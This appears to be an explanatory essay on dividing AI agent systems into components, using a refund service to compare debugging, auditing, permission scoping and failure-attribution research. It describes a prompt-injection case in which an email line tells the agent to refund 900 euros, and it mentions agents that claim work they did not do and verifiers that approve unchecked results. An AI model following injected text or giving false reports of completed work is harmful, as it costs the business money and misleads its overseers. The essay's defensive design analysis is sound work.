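# Why agent systems are split into specialised components: debugging, auditing, scoped permissions and replacement

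## What it means to split an agent into components

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. Companies use agents to write code, search documents and deal with customers. For a job with several parts, a developer can build one agent that holds every tool and makes every decision, or divide the work among several narrower components, each with its own instructions, data and permissions.

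Builders give two kinds of reason for dividing an agent's work among components. The first is accuracy, since the divided system may get more answers right. The second is governance, since people may find it easier to locate a fault, trace an action to whoever authorised it, limit the damage from a mistake, and replace a part. Dividing the work could improve one while making the other worse, and most experiments measure only accuracy.

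### The parts of an agent

The base model is the language model alone, which takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, explains in its glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) that the model has no memory between calls and no loop to run it repeatedly. It can write a request to use a tool, meaning an action outside the model such as a database query or a payment, but other software has to carry out the request.

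That other software is the harness. It calls the model, reads the tool request, runs the tool, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again until the job is done. The text that the model receives at each call is its context: instructions, the conversation so far, tool results. If a customer's order history is not in the context, it plays no part in the model's decision. An agent is the model and the harness together. (Usage varies, and Hugging Face concedes that many of these terms have no universally accepted definition.)

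One agent can also start others. An orchestrator divides a task, starts an agent, called a subagent, for each part, and combines the results. Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* gives an example from customer support. An order lookup can add more than 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of purchase history to the context of an agent diagnosing a technical fault. A lookup subagent reads the history in its own context and returns only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. The point where that summary passes between the two components is a boundary, and the builder can record, check or refuse anything that crosses it.

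A trace is the ordered record of a run's model calls, tool calls and messages. An auditor needs both the trace and the outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes them because a trace can end with an agent saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

### A refund service, built two ways

Suppose an online shop wants to automate its refunds. The service must be able to read customer email, read orders, issue refunds and send replies.

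In Design A, one agent has all four. The customer's email, the order record and the shop's instructions all go into the same context, and the model that reads them can also pay out money.

Design B has four components. A mail reader turns each email into a ticket, a record with fixed fields such as order number, reason and amount claimed. An order lookup takes the order number and returns the order; its credentials let it read orders but not change them. A refund component receives the ticket and the order, and can refund at most 100 euros. A reply writer then tells the customer what happened. Ordinary code can pass each output to the next component, so Design B needs no orchestrator. The mail reader and the reply writer need a language model because they handle free text, but the order lookup doesn't.

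Suppose an email contains a line telling the system to refund 900 euros. Text that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction is called a prompt injection. In Design A, the agent that reads the line can also pay refunds, so the shop can lose 900 euros if the refund tool has no limit of its own. In Design B, the mail reader may follow the same instruction, but it cannot pay. It can write a false ticket, and the refund component might then pay up to 100 euros.

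A builder could put the same 100-euro limit on the refund tool in Design A, so the cap does not come from the division. The division in Design B prevents the component that reads strangers' text from paying anybody. Comparisons between divided and undivided systems often mix up these two differences.

### Contexts, permissions and infrastructure

Design B gives each component its own context and permissions. Many real systems separate only one of these, or something else, but people describe all of them as "splitting the agent".

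Components with separate contexts have different instructions and see different text, but they may share the same credentials. Subagents in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can work this way. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each subagent runs in its own context window, but the built-in ones inherit the parent conversation's permissions, with some tools removed, and a custom subagent inherits every tool unless its author lists the ones it may use. A refund service with four prompts and one full-access credential would look like Design B on a diagram but have much the same exposure as Design A. Separate contexts still reduce the irrelevant text involved in each decision, and most of the argument for better accuracy rests on this. They also let an engineer read each handoff when looking for a fault, and let a builder rewrite one component's instructions without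 touching the others'. But they don't stop a manipulated component from using a credential it shares with the rest.

Giving components separate permissions means giving them different credentials. Amazon Web Services' *Design specialized agents following actor model principles* recommends running each agent under a dedicated role limited to the resources its function requires. This follows the principle of least privilege, under which each component holds only the permissions its current job needs. If the mail reader sends a refund request, the payment system rejects it, whatever text the model has processed. This kind of split limits damage. It also helps an auditor, because the payment log can show which component's credential was used for a request. It does little to explain why a permitted refund was wrong, and there is no obvious reason it would make the model more accurate.

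Splitting the infrastructure is less familiar, and it can be done even when there is only one agent. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that at first kept everything in a single container, a packaged environment in which programs run. When a session hung, engineers could see only a stream of events, which looked the same whether the cause was a bug in the harness, a lost packet or a dead container. They could have opened a shell inside the container to find out more, but the container often held user data, so in practice they could not debug it.

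The engineers then separated three components: the session, an append-only log of everything that happens; the harness, which runs the model's loop; and the sandbox, where the model's code executes. If a sandbox dies, the harness receives an ordinary tool error and can start a new one. If the harness crashes, a new harness reads the log and resumes from the last event. Code in the sandbox cannot reach credentials, which are either kept in a vault behind a proxy or already wired into the resource that needs them. Anthropic also reports that the median wait for a session's first token fell by roughly 60%, because a session no longer has to wait for a container it may never use. This is the company's account of its own product, but the mechanism is plausible. Using separate contexts, however, usually adds cost.

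Separate infrastructure can provide a durable record, faster diagnosis of mechanical failures, replaceable machinery and some protection for credentials. But Design A would still have one agent with four powers if it ran on this infrastructure. If the model misreads a customer's email, the misreading will be somewhere in the log, but not separated from the rest of the agent's work.

### Parnas and Simon on modularity

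Software engineers had worked out much of the reasoning for splitting systems into components before 1975. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) divided a small indexing program into modules in two ways. The first made each processing step a module: reading the lines, shifting the words, sorting and printing. Because these modules all relied on the same storage format, a change in how the program packed characters into memory meant changing every one of them. The second gave storage to a single module, and the others requested characters from it through function calls, so the same change required changing only that module. The two versions could be identical once assembled and running, but a programmer needed to know less to change the second.

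He advised listing the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and hiding each one inside a module whose interface reveals as little of it as possible. He wrote that starting from a flowchart is "almost always incorrect".

Design B looks like a flowchart (read, look up, refund, reply), and it passes Parnas's test only in part. The order lookup hides the shop's database and the refund component hides the payment provider, so the shop can change either one without touching the mail reader. But the ticket acts as the shared storage format, and adding a field for currency would mean changing the mail reader, the refund component and probably the reply writer. Design B also separates components by their powers, an advantage Parnas had no reason to consider, so the boundary in front of the payment system is useful even if nothing behind it ever changes.

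Parnas expected modules to speed up development by letting separate groups work on them, to let developers change one module without changing the others, and to let people study a system one module at a time. A 1970 textbook by Gauthier and Pont, which he quotes, adds that errors can be traced to particular modules. These benefits don't include auditing or scoped permissions, so the classic argument for modularity supports splitting agents for debugging and replacement, but the other two reasons need separate support.

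Ten years earlier, Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) described when a system can be studied one part at a time. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak, but not negligible, compared with those inside them. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behaviour.

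He illustrates this with a building whose well-insulated rooms are each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After some days, the temperature is even throughout the building. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the temperature of the building. If a divided agent system has this property, an engineer can inspect the ticket, the order record and the refund decision, and look inside a component only when its output is wrong.

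Simon also has a parable about two watchmakers whose customers keep interrupting them. One builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, while the other builds each 1,000-part watch as a single piece, which falls apart whenever he puts it down unfinished. If the chance of interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, the second man takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. A finished, stored ticket is like a subassembly because if the reply writer crashes, the system does not have to read the email again.

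Whether an agent system is nearly decomposable is an empirical question, and some plainly are not. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a framework for studying risks from interactions between agents in companies, describes a customer who collects credits from several service agents. Each credit is within the issuing agent's limit, but the total exceeds the company's cap. Checking any one agent would not reveal the problem. Design B has the same weakness, since three emails can produce three refunds of 90 euros unless some component keeps count per customer.

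### Where the analogy strains

Parnas's modules had specifications, so a caller of his storage module could know exactly what it would return. In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) argue that debugging, reuse and modularity all depend on specifications, and that components built on language models mostly lack them. They distinguish a statement of what a task should accomplish from a way to verify that an output accomplishes it. "Solve x³ − x = 0" provides both, since anyone can substitute the answer back into the equation, while "Read this email and fill in the ticket" provides neither precisely.

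Fixed message formats let the receiving component check that a message is complete, and they give the builder a fixed place to attach logging. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that hands over a claim number, policy number, date, amount and list of documents instead of a paragraph of prose. But Stoica and colleagues note that such formats typically describe the syntax of an output, not its meaning.

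Suppose a customer writes that she paid 80 euros for two identical lamps and one arrived broken. The mail reader enters 80 as the amount claimed. The ticket is well formed, the order record confirms an 80-euro purchase, and the sum is under the cap, so the refund component pays twice what the shop owes. The mistake can only be found by checking the email, which Design B withholds from the refund component to protect the payment step from injected instructions.

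The receiver can also misinterpret a correct message. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a study of the protocols that agents use to communicate, describes loosely defined formats in which agents interpret basic fields such as "metadata" differently. *AgentAsk* (2025) sorts 824 handoff errors into types, including missing units or conditions and names that no longer refer to the same thing for both agents. Errors can also build up along a chain. In an experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a sequence of agents turned an experiment report into advertising copy, and the meaning drifted along the way. The paper hypothesises that this happened because the later agents never had the original report to check against.

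Agents differ from ordinary software in two more ways that matter for the refund service. Ordinary software can treat a text field purely as data, but a language model may follow an instruction from any part of its input, as *LLMON* (2026), a proposal for a markup language for prompts, points out. A free-text "reason" field in the ticket therefore weakens the separation between the mail reader and a refund component that runs on a model. Agents also vary from run to run. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials succeeds in three out of three only about 42% of the time. Testing such a component or its replacement therefore takes many runs to estimate a success rate.

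### The claims in dispute

AWS puts the case for division about as strongly as anyone: a failure stays inside the agent where it occurred, small agents are simpler to test, and each one can be replaced on its own schedule. It offers no measurements. Taken apart, the governance case consists of claims that can fail separately:

- When a result is wrong, recorded handoffs lead an engineer to the responsible component more reliably than one long trace would.
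- The records of a divided system connect each action to the component that took it and to the authority behind it.
- Separate credentials limit what a mistaken or manipulated component can do, and the limits hold even though components send one another messages.
- A builder can replace one component and leave the others alone.

The accuracy claim stands apart from all of these, and so does the question of whether the benefits justify what the handoffs cost.

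The main counterclaim is that better base models make the division unnecessary. Anthropic has seen teams spend months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then match their results by improving a single agent's prompt, and it expects its own thresholds for splitting to "shift as models improve". For example, its engineers added context resets to their own harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks prematurely as it neared its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the resets became what Anthropic called "dead weight".

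This is a serious objection to dividing a system to improve accuracy, but it is much less clear that it applies to dividing one to restrict permissions. A stronger model would fill in the lamp ticket correctly more often, but the shop might still prefer that the component that reads strangers' email be unable to send them money. Anthropic even argues that stronger models weaken one common safeguard, the narrowly scoped token, because a narrow scope relies on an assumption about what the model cannot do with limited access.

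## Finding the component that failed

The claim about debugging is the easiest to test on a single case, such as the lamp refund, where the shop paid 80 euros but owed only 40. Suppose a bookkeeper notices the error a week later, and an engineer has to find and repair the part of Design B that failed.

### From complaint to repair

She starts with the trace, which will only help if it holds the full text that went into each model call, the instructions and model version in use that day, and every tool result. A summary isn't enough, and she can't rely on looking up the order again because the record may have changed since.

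Next she reads what crossed each boundary, in order. The email mentions two lamps for 80 euros, one of them broken. The ticket has 80 in the amount field, which is the price of both lamps. The order record is correct, the refund matches the ticket, and the reply matches the refund. The ticket, which the mail reader wrote, is therefore the earliest record with an error. She has found this by reading a few short texts and has not yet looked inside any component.

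Then she replays the mail reader alone on the saved email, perhaps twenty times, since its output varies from run to run. If eighteen of the twenty tickets show 80 euros, the instructions or the ticket format are probably at fault. If only one does, rewriting the instructions may not help much, and adding a check after the mail reader is more likely to help. She can replay this component as often as she likes because it can't take actions. Replaying the refund component would pay the customer again, so she needs a dummy payment system for that one.

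Suppose she adds a field for the number of items affected. She runs the changed mail reader on the lamp email, then on a few hundred old emails for which the shop knows the right tickets, and finally reruns the whole chain. The last step is necessary because the refund component now receives a ticket with a new field, and if it ignores that field, the customer still gets 80 euros.

An engineer working on Design A also has a trace and can restart the model from any saved call, but she may not have the ticket. The single agent could have gone from the email to the refund in one call, in which case the only record of the misreading is the refund itself and whatever the model wrote before it called the tool. Design B has a real advantage here. However, this example favours Design B because the error is in one component and shows up in one field.

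### Testing at the boundaries

The shop has to test each component separately to find out which is weakest overall. Suppose the mail reader, the refund component and the reply writer each do their job correctly 97% of the time, their errors are independent, and any one error spoils the result. The service then gets 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or 91.3%, of its cases right. If the mail reader is right only 93% of the time and the other two 99%, the service gets 0.93 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 91.1%, of its cases right. Over a thousand refunds, the first service produces about 87 bad outcomes and the second about 89, and no realistic test of final results would tell them apart.

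The two services still need different repairs. Raising the mail reader's accuracy to 99% lifts the lopsided service to 97.0%, but the same change lifts the even service only to 93.1% and leaves the engineer two more components to improve. If the shop tests each component on 300 saved inputs with known correct outputs, it should expect about nine errors from every component in the even service. In the lopsided service, it should expect about 21 from the mail reader and three from each of the others.

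Somebody has to write down those 900 correct outputs, and the inputs have to be correct as well. If the shop tests the refund component on tickets that the mail reader wrote, the test will count the mail reader's mistakes against the refund component. The assumption that the components fail independently is also doubtful, since a confusing email may cause both the mail reader and the reply writer to make mistakes.

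Failures like the three 90-euro refunds can also happen when every component scores well. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous systems, points out that component checks therefore cannot replace checks on the whole system.

### How often the right component gets the blame

Most multi-agent systems are messier than Design B. Their agents each take many turns, exchange free text and browse the web, and a failed run can exceed a hundred steps. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can read the log of such a run and identify the agent and the step at fault.

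Finding the component that failed requires a definition of fault. A mistaken action in a failed run is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one, leaving everything before it unchanged and letting the later steps adjust, would make the run succeed. A run may contain several decisive errors, and the earliest one counts as the fault. This is the same test as the engineer's replay, except that three human experts judged what a correction would have changed and did not rerun the systems.

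The resulting benchmark, Who&When, has 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Of these, 126 come from teams of agents that an algorithm assembled for each question, with logs of at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system with an orchestrator and specialists for jobs such as web browsing and reading files. Its logs have up to 130 steps. The three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their first answers.

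Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o search the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log that contained the error. Reading the whole log at once was best for identifying the agent responsible, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, and going step by step was best for identifying the faulty step, at 14.2%. On the longest logs, step accuracy fell to nearly zero.

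Newer methods do much better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports the best published step accuracy on this benchmark as of October 2026. Its method, EMFA, narrowly beats CHIEF, also from 2026. The figures in the table below are percentages, and none of the methods had access to the correct answer to the task.

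| Method | Hand-built system: agent | Hand-built system: step | Generated systems: agent | Generated systems: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Whole log at once (2025) | 53.4 | 3.5 | 51.1 | 13.5 |
| One step at a time (2025) | 32.8 | 8.8 | 26.0 | 15.3 |
| CHIEF (2026) | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA (2026) | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

EMFA starts at the step where the failure became visible and traces back to the earlier steps that supplied the information it used. It then goes forward through those steps, marking where an error entered, where later agents passed it on and where it was corrected. A separate pass looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and the model judges whether repairing each one would have saved the run. When Liao and colleagues removed the tracing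 and kept only the search for loops, step accuracy on the hand-built system fell from 32.8% to 1.7%.

Small differences in these scores call for caution, since there are only 58 hand-built logs and EMFA's lead over CHIEF in step accuracy amounts to two of them. The results are also weak evidence of what the best current models could do. Liao and colleagues got their highest scores with GPT-4o, an old model, and lower ones with three newer open-weight models, and none of the four is among the strongest available. The agents that failed also ran largely on GPT-4o, and newer agents may fail in other ways.

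Agent accuracy is also a lenient measure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a prediction can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent, because an agent may act many times in one run. EMFA's scores on the hand-built system imply that this happened in about 41% of logs. If the web browser agent failed and the prediction picks the wrong one of its forty turns, an engineer knows which agent's instructions to check but still has to find the turn where it failed.

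In Design B the mail reader acts once per refund, so identifying the component also identifies the step. This is an argument for narrow components that run once and hand over, rather than teams of agents that talk to each other. An experiment in Who&When gives it some support. Zhang and colleagues had the model name an agent from the whole log and then search only that agent's steps. Its accuracy at identifying the faulty step on the hand-built system rose from 7.9% to 12.3%, but the procedure used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the log once.

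Methods that are unreliable at attributing single failures can still be useful across many failures. Despite their errors, all three of the original methods correctly identified the web browser as the agent responsible for most of the hand-built system's failures. The shop wanted this kind of answer about its lopsided service, and it could get a rough one without writing 900 correct outputs.

### Why the first visible error misleads

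The lamp ticket passed every automatic check, and nobody noticed the error until a bookkeeper compared the refund with the damage. By then the refund component and the reply writer had each produced a wrong output from a wrong input. Someone who starts from the complaint sees those outputs before the ticket, and both look like mistakes.

A later component can also make a weak input look stronger than it was. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline of agents that had to estimate a probability. The later stages produced a confident figure without checking whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. Such a run has two faults, thin research and a missing check, and fixing either might have been enough.

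The failed component is harder to identify when several components could each have prevented the failure. In the lamp case, the mail reader could have entered 40, the refund component could have checked the order, found two lamps and asked how many were broken, and the ticket's designer could have included a quantity. Who&When attributes such failures to the earliest error, which here would be the mail reader's. That is a reasonable convention for a benchmark, but the easiest repair may be in a later component. The convention also gives an odd answer for the three 90-euro refunds, because cancelling any one of them would have kept the total down, and the refund component followed its instructions each time.

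*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how much experts agree when nobody imposes a convention. Three annotators independently reviewed 289 runs and marked every step they thought contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one annotator, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The annotators often disagreed about what the system should have done. For example, one expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it was fine to start by writing code.

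In and colleagues conclude that language models looked bad at attribution because earlier benchmarks accepted one answer where several were defensible. In their own benchmark, models rank the suspect steps and get more credit when the steps that experts agreed on are near the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than random guessing, scoring 0.44 against 0.13 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on logs from the hand-built system and 0.79 against 0.31 on logs from the generated systems. But In and colleagues changed the scoring and used mostly newer models at the same time, so we can't tell from their results how much the old scoring contributed to the earlier poor results. EMFA and CHIEF score well above chance even when only one answer is accepted.

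An engineer may find a short list of components that could have failed more useful than a single answer, because she can replay three components on their saved inputs in an afternoon. The disagreement matters more when someone wants to assign responsibility, because a confident answer about which agent was to blame may reflect one reader's view of how the job should have gone.

The cause of a failure can be ambiguous in undivided systems too. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) studied misunderstandings in 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents. Two human annotators agreed on the symptom 79% of the time, but on the cause only 65%.

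### How many failures arise between agents

If most failures came from exchanges between agents, dividing a system into agents would create most of the faults that the division helps to locate. The figures usually cited on this come from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six expert annotators read runs of seven multi-agent frameworks without a fixed list of categories, then revised their definitions in rounds until independent annotators applied them consistently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The resulting taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the design of the system, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the result. A language model later applied the labels to a much larger collection, which holds 1,642 traces according to *The Ineliminable Anchor*.

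Misalignment between agents accounts for about 32% of the failures, but many of these can also occur when an agent works alone. Mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its action make up 13.2 of those 32 percentage points. Another 6.8 points are failures to ask for clarification, and a lone agent can also fail to ask its user. Cases where one agent ignores what another told it, which require two agents, make up 1.9 points.

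So the share of failures that could happen only with more than one agent is probably well below a third. The count also misses some of these failures, because it treats an agent stepping outside its assigned role as a fault in system design, even though roles exist only when the work is divided. But on these figures most failures begin inside a component or in the instructions its builder wrote. Inspecting components one at a time is a sensible way to look for those failures, and the repair will often be to the instructions.

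The proportions may not carry over to a system like Design B. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the systems behind MAST share an orchestrator and a workspace. Three of the 14 modes (repeating steps, losing the conversation history and restarting the conversation) do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. Such systems have other failures instead, which can occur only when agents hold separate private information. The lamp ticket resembles these failures because the refund component had no access to the email that would have exposed the mistake.

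### The missing comparison

None of this shows that a divided system is easier to debug than an undivided one, because Who&When, the benchmark of multiple attributions and MAST all draw only on multi-agent systems. A step accuracy of 33% looks poor, but it could be even lower for one agent doing the same tasks with one long trace, and there is no matching figure for that case.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) comes closer to comparing single-agent and multi-agent systems. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with full traces from systems that researchers can rerun, and 44 of those runs come from SWE-Agent, a single agent with tools. But SWE-Agent repaired software while the multi-agent systems answered questions from other benchmarks, so any difference in how easily people or models find the fault would mix the effect of the architecture with the effect of the task.

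*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of a system in which agents write programs and prove them correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. In one version, a single agent writes, reads the error messages and tries again. The other version breaks the proof into subgoals and gives each to its own agent. If one of these agents finds its subgoal unprovable, the system changes the program and can reuse the proofs of unaffected subgoals.

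An engineer debugging the system would want the divided version, because it shows at any moment which subgoals have a proof and which one is blocking progress. Gloeckle and colleagues call its progress "easily interpretable" for this reason. But the undivided agent solved more problems with three of the four models they tested in both versions. With Claude Opus 4.5, it solved 74.1% of one benchmark, against 66.7% for the divided system, even though the divided system had a larger nominal allowance of turns. Only Gemini 3 Pro did better in the divided system, by about two points.

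It is unclear how widely the lesson about debugging applies. The remark on interpretability is an observation, not a measured result. Lean also provides an exact statement of what each part must deliver and a checker that cannot accept a bad result, and the refund service has neither. Where a builder can get boundaries like that, locating a fault is nearly automatic. A boundary that only enforces the format of a ticket helps much less.

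None of these studies measures how long a repair takes, in split or unsplit systems, which is what a manager would most like to know. The nearest figures are for how long annotators took to read logs from multi-agent systems and judge what had gone wrong, without repairing anything. The annotators working for In and colleagues needed about 31 minutes per log from the hand-built system, where logs averaged 33 steps, and 14 minutes per log from the generated systems, where logs averaged eight.

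To test whether splitting the system speeds up repair, someone could build the refund service both ways with the same model and tools, then plant the same faults in each version, such as a misleading instruction or a lookup that returns stale orders. They would time how long engineers take to get from the complaint to a repair that still works when old cases are rerun. Until someone does this, the case for faster repair rests on the reasoning in the lamp example and on long experience with ordinary software, whose modules have more precise specifications than agent components do.

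### Checkers that look before the money moves

Diagnosis starts after the damage, but a builder can also put a checker at a boundary to catch the fault while it is still only a wrong ticket. Ordinary code can do some checks, such as refusing a refund larger than the order. Catching the lamp error requires rereading the email and comparing it with the ticket. A second model can do this without permission to make payments, so the component that issues payments still never receives a stranger's text. The checker does receive that text, so an injected instruction might fool both it and the model that wrote the ticket.

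*Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026), published by Cognition, describes an agent that reviews pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) written by Devin, the company's coding agent. The reviewer starts with a clean context containing only the code change, without the user's request or the hours of work that led to the change, and looks up whatever else it needs. In practice, it finds an average of two bugs per pull request. About 58% of these bugs are severe, meaning logic errors, missing edge cases or security holes.

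Yan reports that review works best when the coding agent and the reviewing agent share no context beforehand, and offers two explanations. The reviewer has to reason from the code itself, so it can question an insecure pattern that the user asked for and the coding agent accepted. Its context is also short, and models tend to miss details as their context grows. Both explanations are plausible, but the post gives no numbers for a reviewer that shares the coding agent's context.

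These are a company's figures about its own product. They count the bugs the reviewer reported, but not the bugs it missed or the reports that were false alarms. Finding two bugs per pull request could mean that the reviewer is thorough or that the coding agent makes many mistakes. Still, the coding agent had already submitted the code when the reviewer reported these bugs, so the second review added something.

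This partly conflicts with advice from Anthropic, which warns against giving coding, testing and review to separate agents because each handoff loses context. But Anthropic makes an exception for a verifier that only tests whether a finished product meets stated criteria, since that doesn't require knowing how the product was built. Cognition also restores the lost context at the end by having Devin, which has the user's request, decide which of the reviewer's findings to act on. Without this filter, the two agents can get stuck in a loop or start work that nobody wanted. This arrangement lets the agent under review dismiss the reviewer's warnings, so a shop that used it for refunds would want to record every dismissal.

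Checkers have their own characteristic failure, which Anthropic calls the "early victory problem". The verifier runs one or two tests, sees them pass and approves the work. Cemri and colleagues found the same problem in the systems they studied, where some verifiers confirmed that a program compiled but didn't check that it did what it was supposed to do. This is worse in one respect than having no checker, because an engineer who later reads the trace will find an approval at the very boundary she should be investigating.

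Wrong approvals are common in runs that fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST categories to agents carrying out diagnostic investigations and found that incorrect verification had the widest gap between failed and successful runs of any failure mode. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, and with GPT-OSS-120B, in 94% and 50%. Part of this gap is almost guaranteed, because any check that passed a wrong final answer was itself wrong. But half of the successful GPT-OSS-120B runs also contained a faulty check, so a good outcome is poor evidence that the checker works.

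Anthropic recommends telling the verifier to run the complete test suite and report every failure, rather than vaguely asking it to make sure things work. It also recommends having the verifier try inputs that should fail. The shop can test its own checker the same way, by adding tickets with known errors, such as an 80-euro refund when only one of two lamps broke, and counting how many the checker stops.

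## Reconstructing who did what and on whose authority

The engineer who repairs the mail reader works for the shop, trusts its logs and wants the next refund to be right. An auditor comes from outside, perhaps from an accounting firm or a regulator, and examines a refund that has already been made. She asks who, if anyone, authorised it, what information the payer had, and whether anybody could have altered the record since. A refund of the right amount can still fail her audit because nobody had the authority to approve it.

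### What a sufficient record holds

For each action, the shop should record the component that acted and its version, its input and output, the tool it called and the values it passed, the credential it used, who or what gave it the task, and the event immediately before the action. The version has to cover the instructions as well as the model, since the auditor must judge a March refund by the rules in force in March. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources on how agents obtain and use permissions, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) would also record the decision made by the software that checked the call, the rule it applied, and any human approval.

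Several of these fields already have standard names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity, has conventions for AI agents that give each agent invocation and tool call its own entry, linked to the entry that started it. In the versions published during 2025, the project still labelled these conventions as in development. They left out prompts and outputs unless the operator switched them on, and had no dedicated field for the authority behind a call. Operators often keep only a sample of traces to save money, which is sensible for monitoring but doesn't help an auditor investigating a refund that isn't in the sample.

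She also needs some assurance that nobody has edited the record. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) describes a common remedy, which its author is building into a product. The logging system signs each entry with a key the agent doesn't hold, ties each signature to the one before it, and stores the result where the agent can't write. If someone later changes a refund from 90 euros to 40, the chain breaks at that entry. The harness or the payment system should write the entries, because an attacker who took over a component that wrote its own could erase the evidence or record a false account. Anthropic's separate session log is also append-only.

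A signature proves that an entry hasn't changed since somebody signed it, but not that the entry was true. A manager who holds the signing key can also change an entry and re-sign the whole chain. The shop can guard against this by giving the latest signature to an outsider every day and by comparing its log with the payment provider's list of refunds. The comparison would also expose a refund with no log entry, which signatures alone might not.

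### One disputed refund

Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days, and the head of customer service has written a standing instruction to refund later returns only if a member of staff has agreed an exception. The auditor asks about a 90-euro refund for a coat that came back after 41 days. In the email, the customer wrote that Marta had told her on the phone it would be fine. Both designs keep careful logs, and the entry for the payment looks like this:

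| Field | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Component and version | Refund agent, version 14 | Refund component, version 6 |
| Input | Whole email, order record, instructions, earlier steps | Ticket, order record, instructions |
| Output | Decision to pay, with the agent's stated reason | Decision to pay, with the component's stated reason |
| Tool call | Refund 90 euros on the coat order | Refund 90 euros on the coat order |
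| Credential | Reads mail and orders, pays, sends replies | Pays refunds up to 100 euros |
| Task given by | Standing instruction from the head of customer service | The same instruction, applied to a ticket from the mail reader |
| Preceding event | Agent's own order lookup | Order lookup's result, with a link to the ticket |

Both entries show that the shop paid, when it paid, under which version of the instructions, and under whose general authority. Design A gets all of this from good logging, so a builder who wants only this information has no reason to split the system into components.

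Design B's entry narrows down the information behind the decision more than Design A's does. In Design A, anything in the agent's context could have led it to pay, including a sentence near the end of a long email. In Design B, the ticket's reason field contains "exception agreed by Marta", and nothing else in the refund component's input could justify paying after 41 days, although the component may have miscounted the days. The auditor can ask the engineer to replay the component with that field empty. If it then refuses nearly every time, the field influenced the decision. She can request the same experiment on Design A, but someone has to guess which part of the email to delete.

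Neither record shows that Marta agreed to anything, because the phone call happened outside both systems. Surapani and colleagues distinguish between how authority passes from one party to another and how information does. Here, the authority to pay came from the head of customer service, but the claim that an exception existed came from the customer, who had no authority to grant one.

Design B makes this harder to notice. The customer wrote that Marta had told her something, and the mail reader shortened this to say that Marta had agreed. An auditor who reads only the ticket sees what looks like a staff decision, and has to follow the link to the email to find that it is a customer's claim. The fix is to add an approval field that only the staff system can fill in, and to instruct the refund component to ignore any exception mentioned elsewhere.

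### Agent identity and delegated authority

A log can link the payment to the refund component only if that component has its own identity. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, treat traceable identity as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They describe growing agreement that an agent should act on its user's behalf with a credential that identifies both of them and limits what the agent may do. If the agent used its user's login instead, every action would look like the user's own.

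OAuth, the standard behind most "log in with Google" buttons, lets people grant an application limited access without handing over a password, and researchers have proposed extending it with credentials for agents. Some systems also record every step of a delegation. Surapani and colleagues describe the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which records the human's authorisation at the start of a session and has each agent that passes the task on add a signed entry. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session identifier can later check the chain of entries without contacting the issuer.

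Products that identify agents don't necessarily cover delegation. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs the requests it sends to websites, so a site can verify that a request came from the agent. But the site can't tell from the signature who asked for the action or how much they allowed. Short-lived subagents also make identification harder. An orchestrator may create and destroy them within seconds, so an auditor needs identifiers for both the instance that acted and the component it was a copy of.

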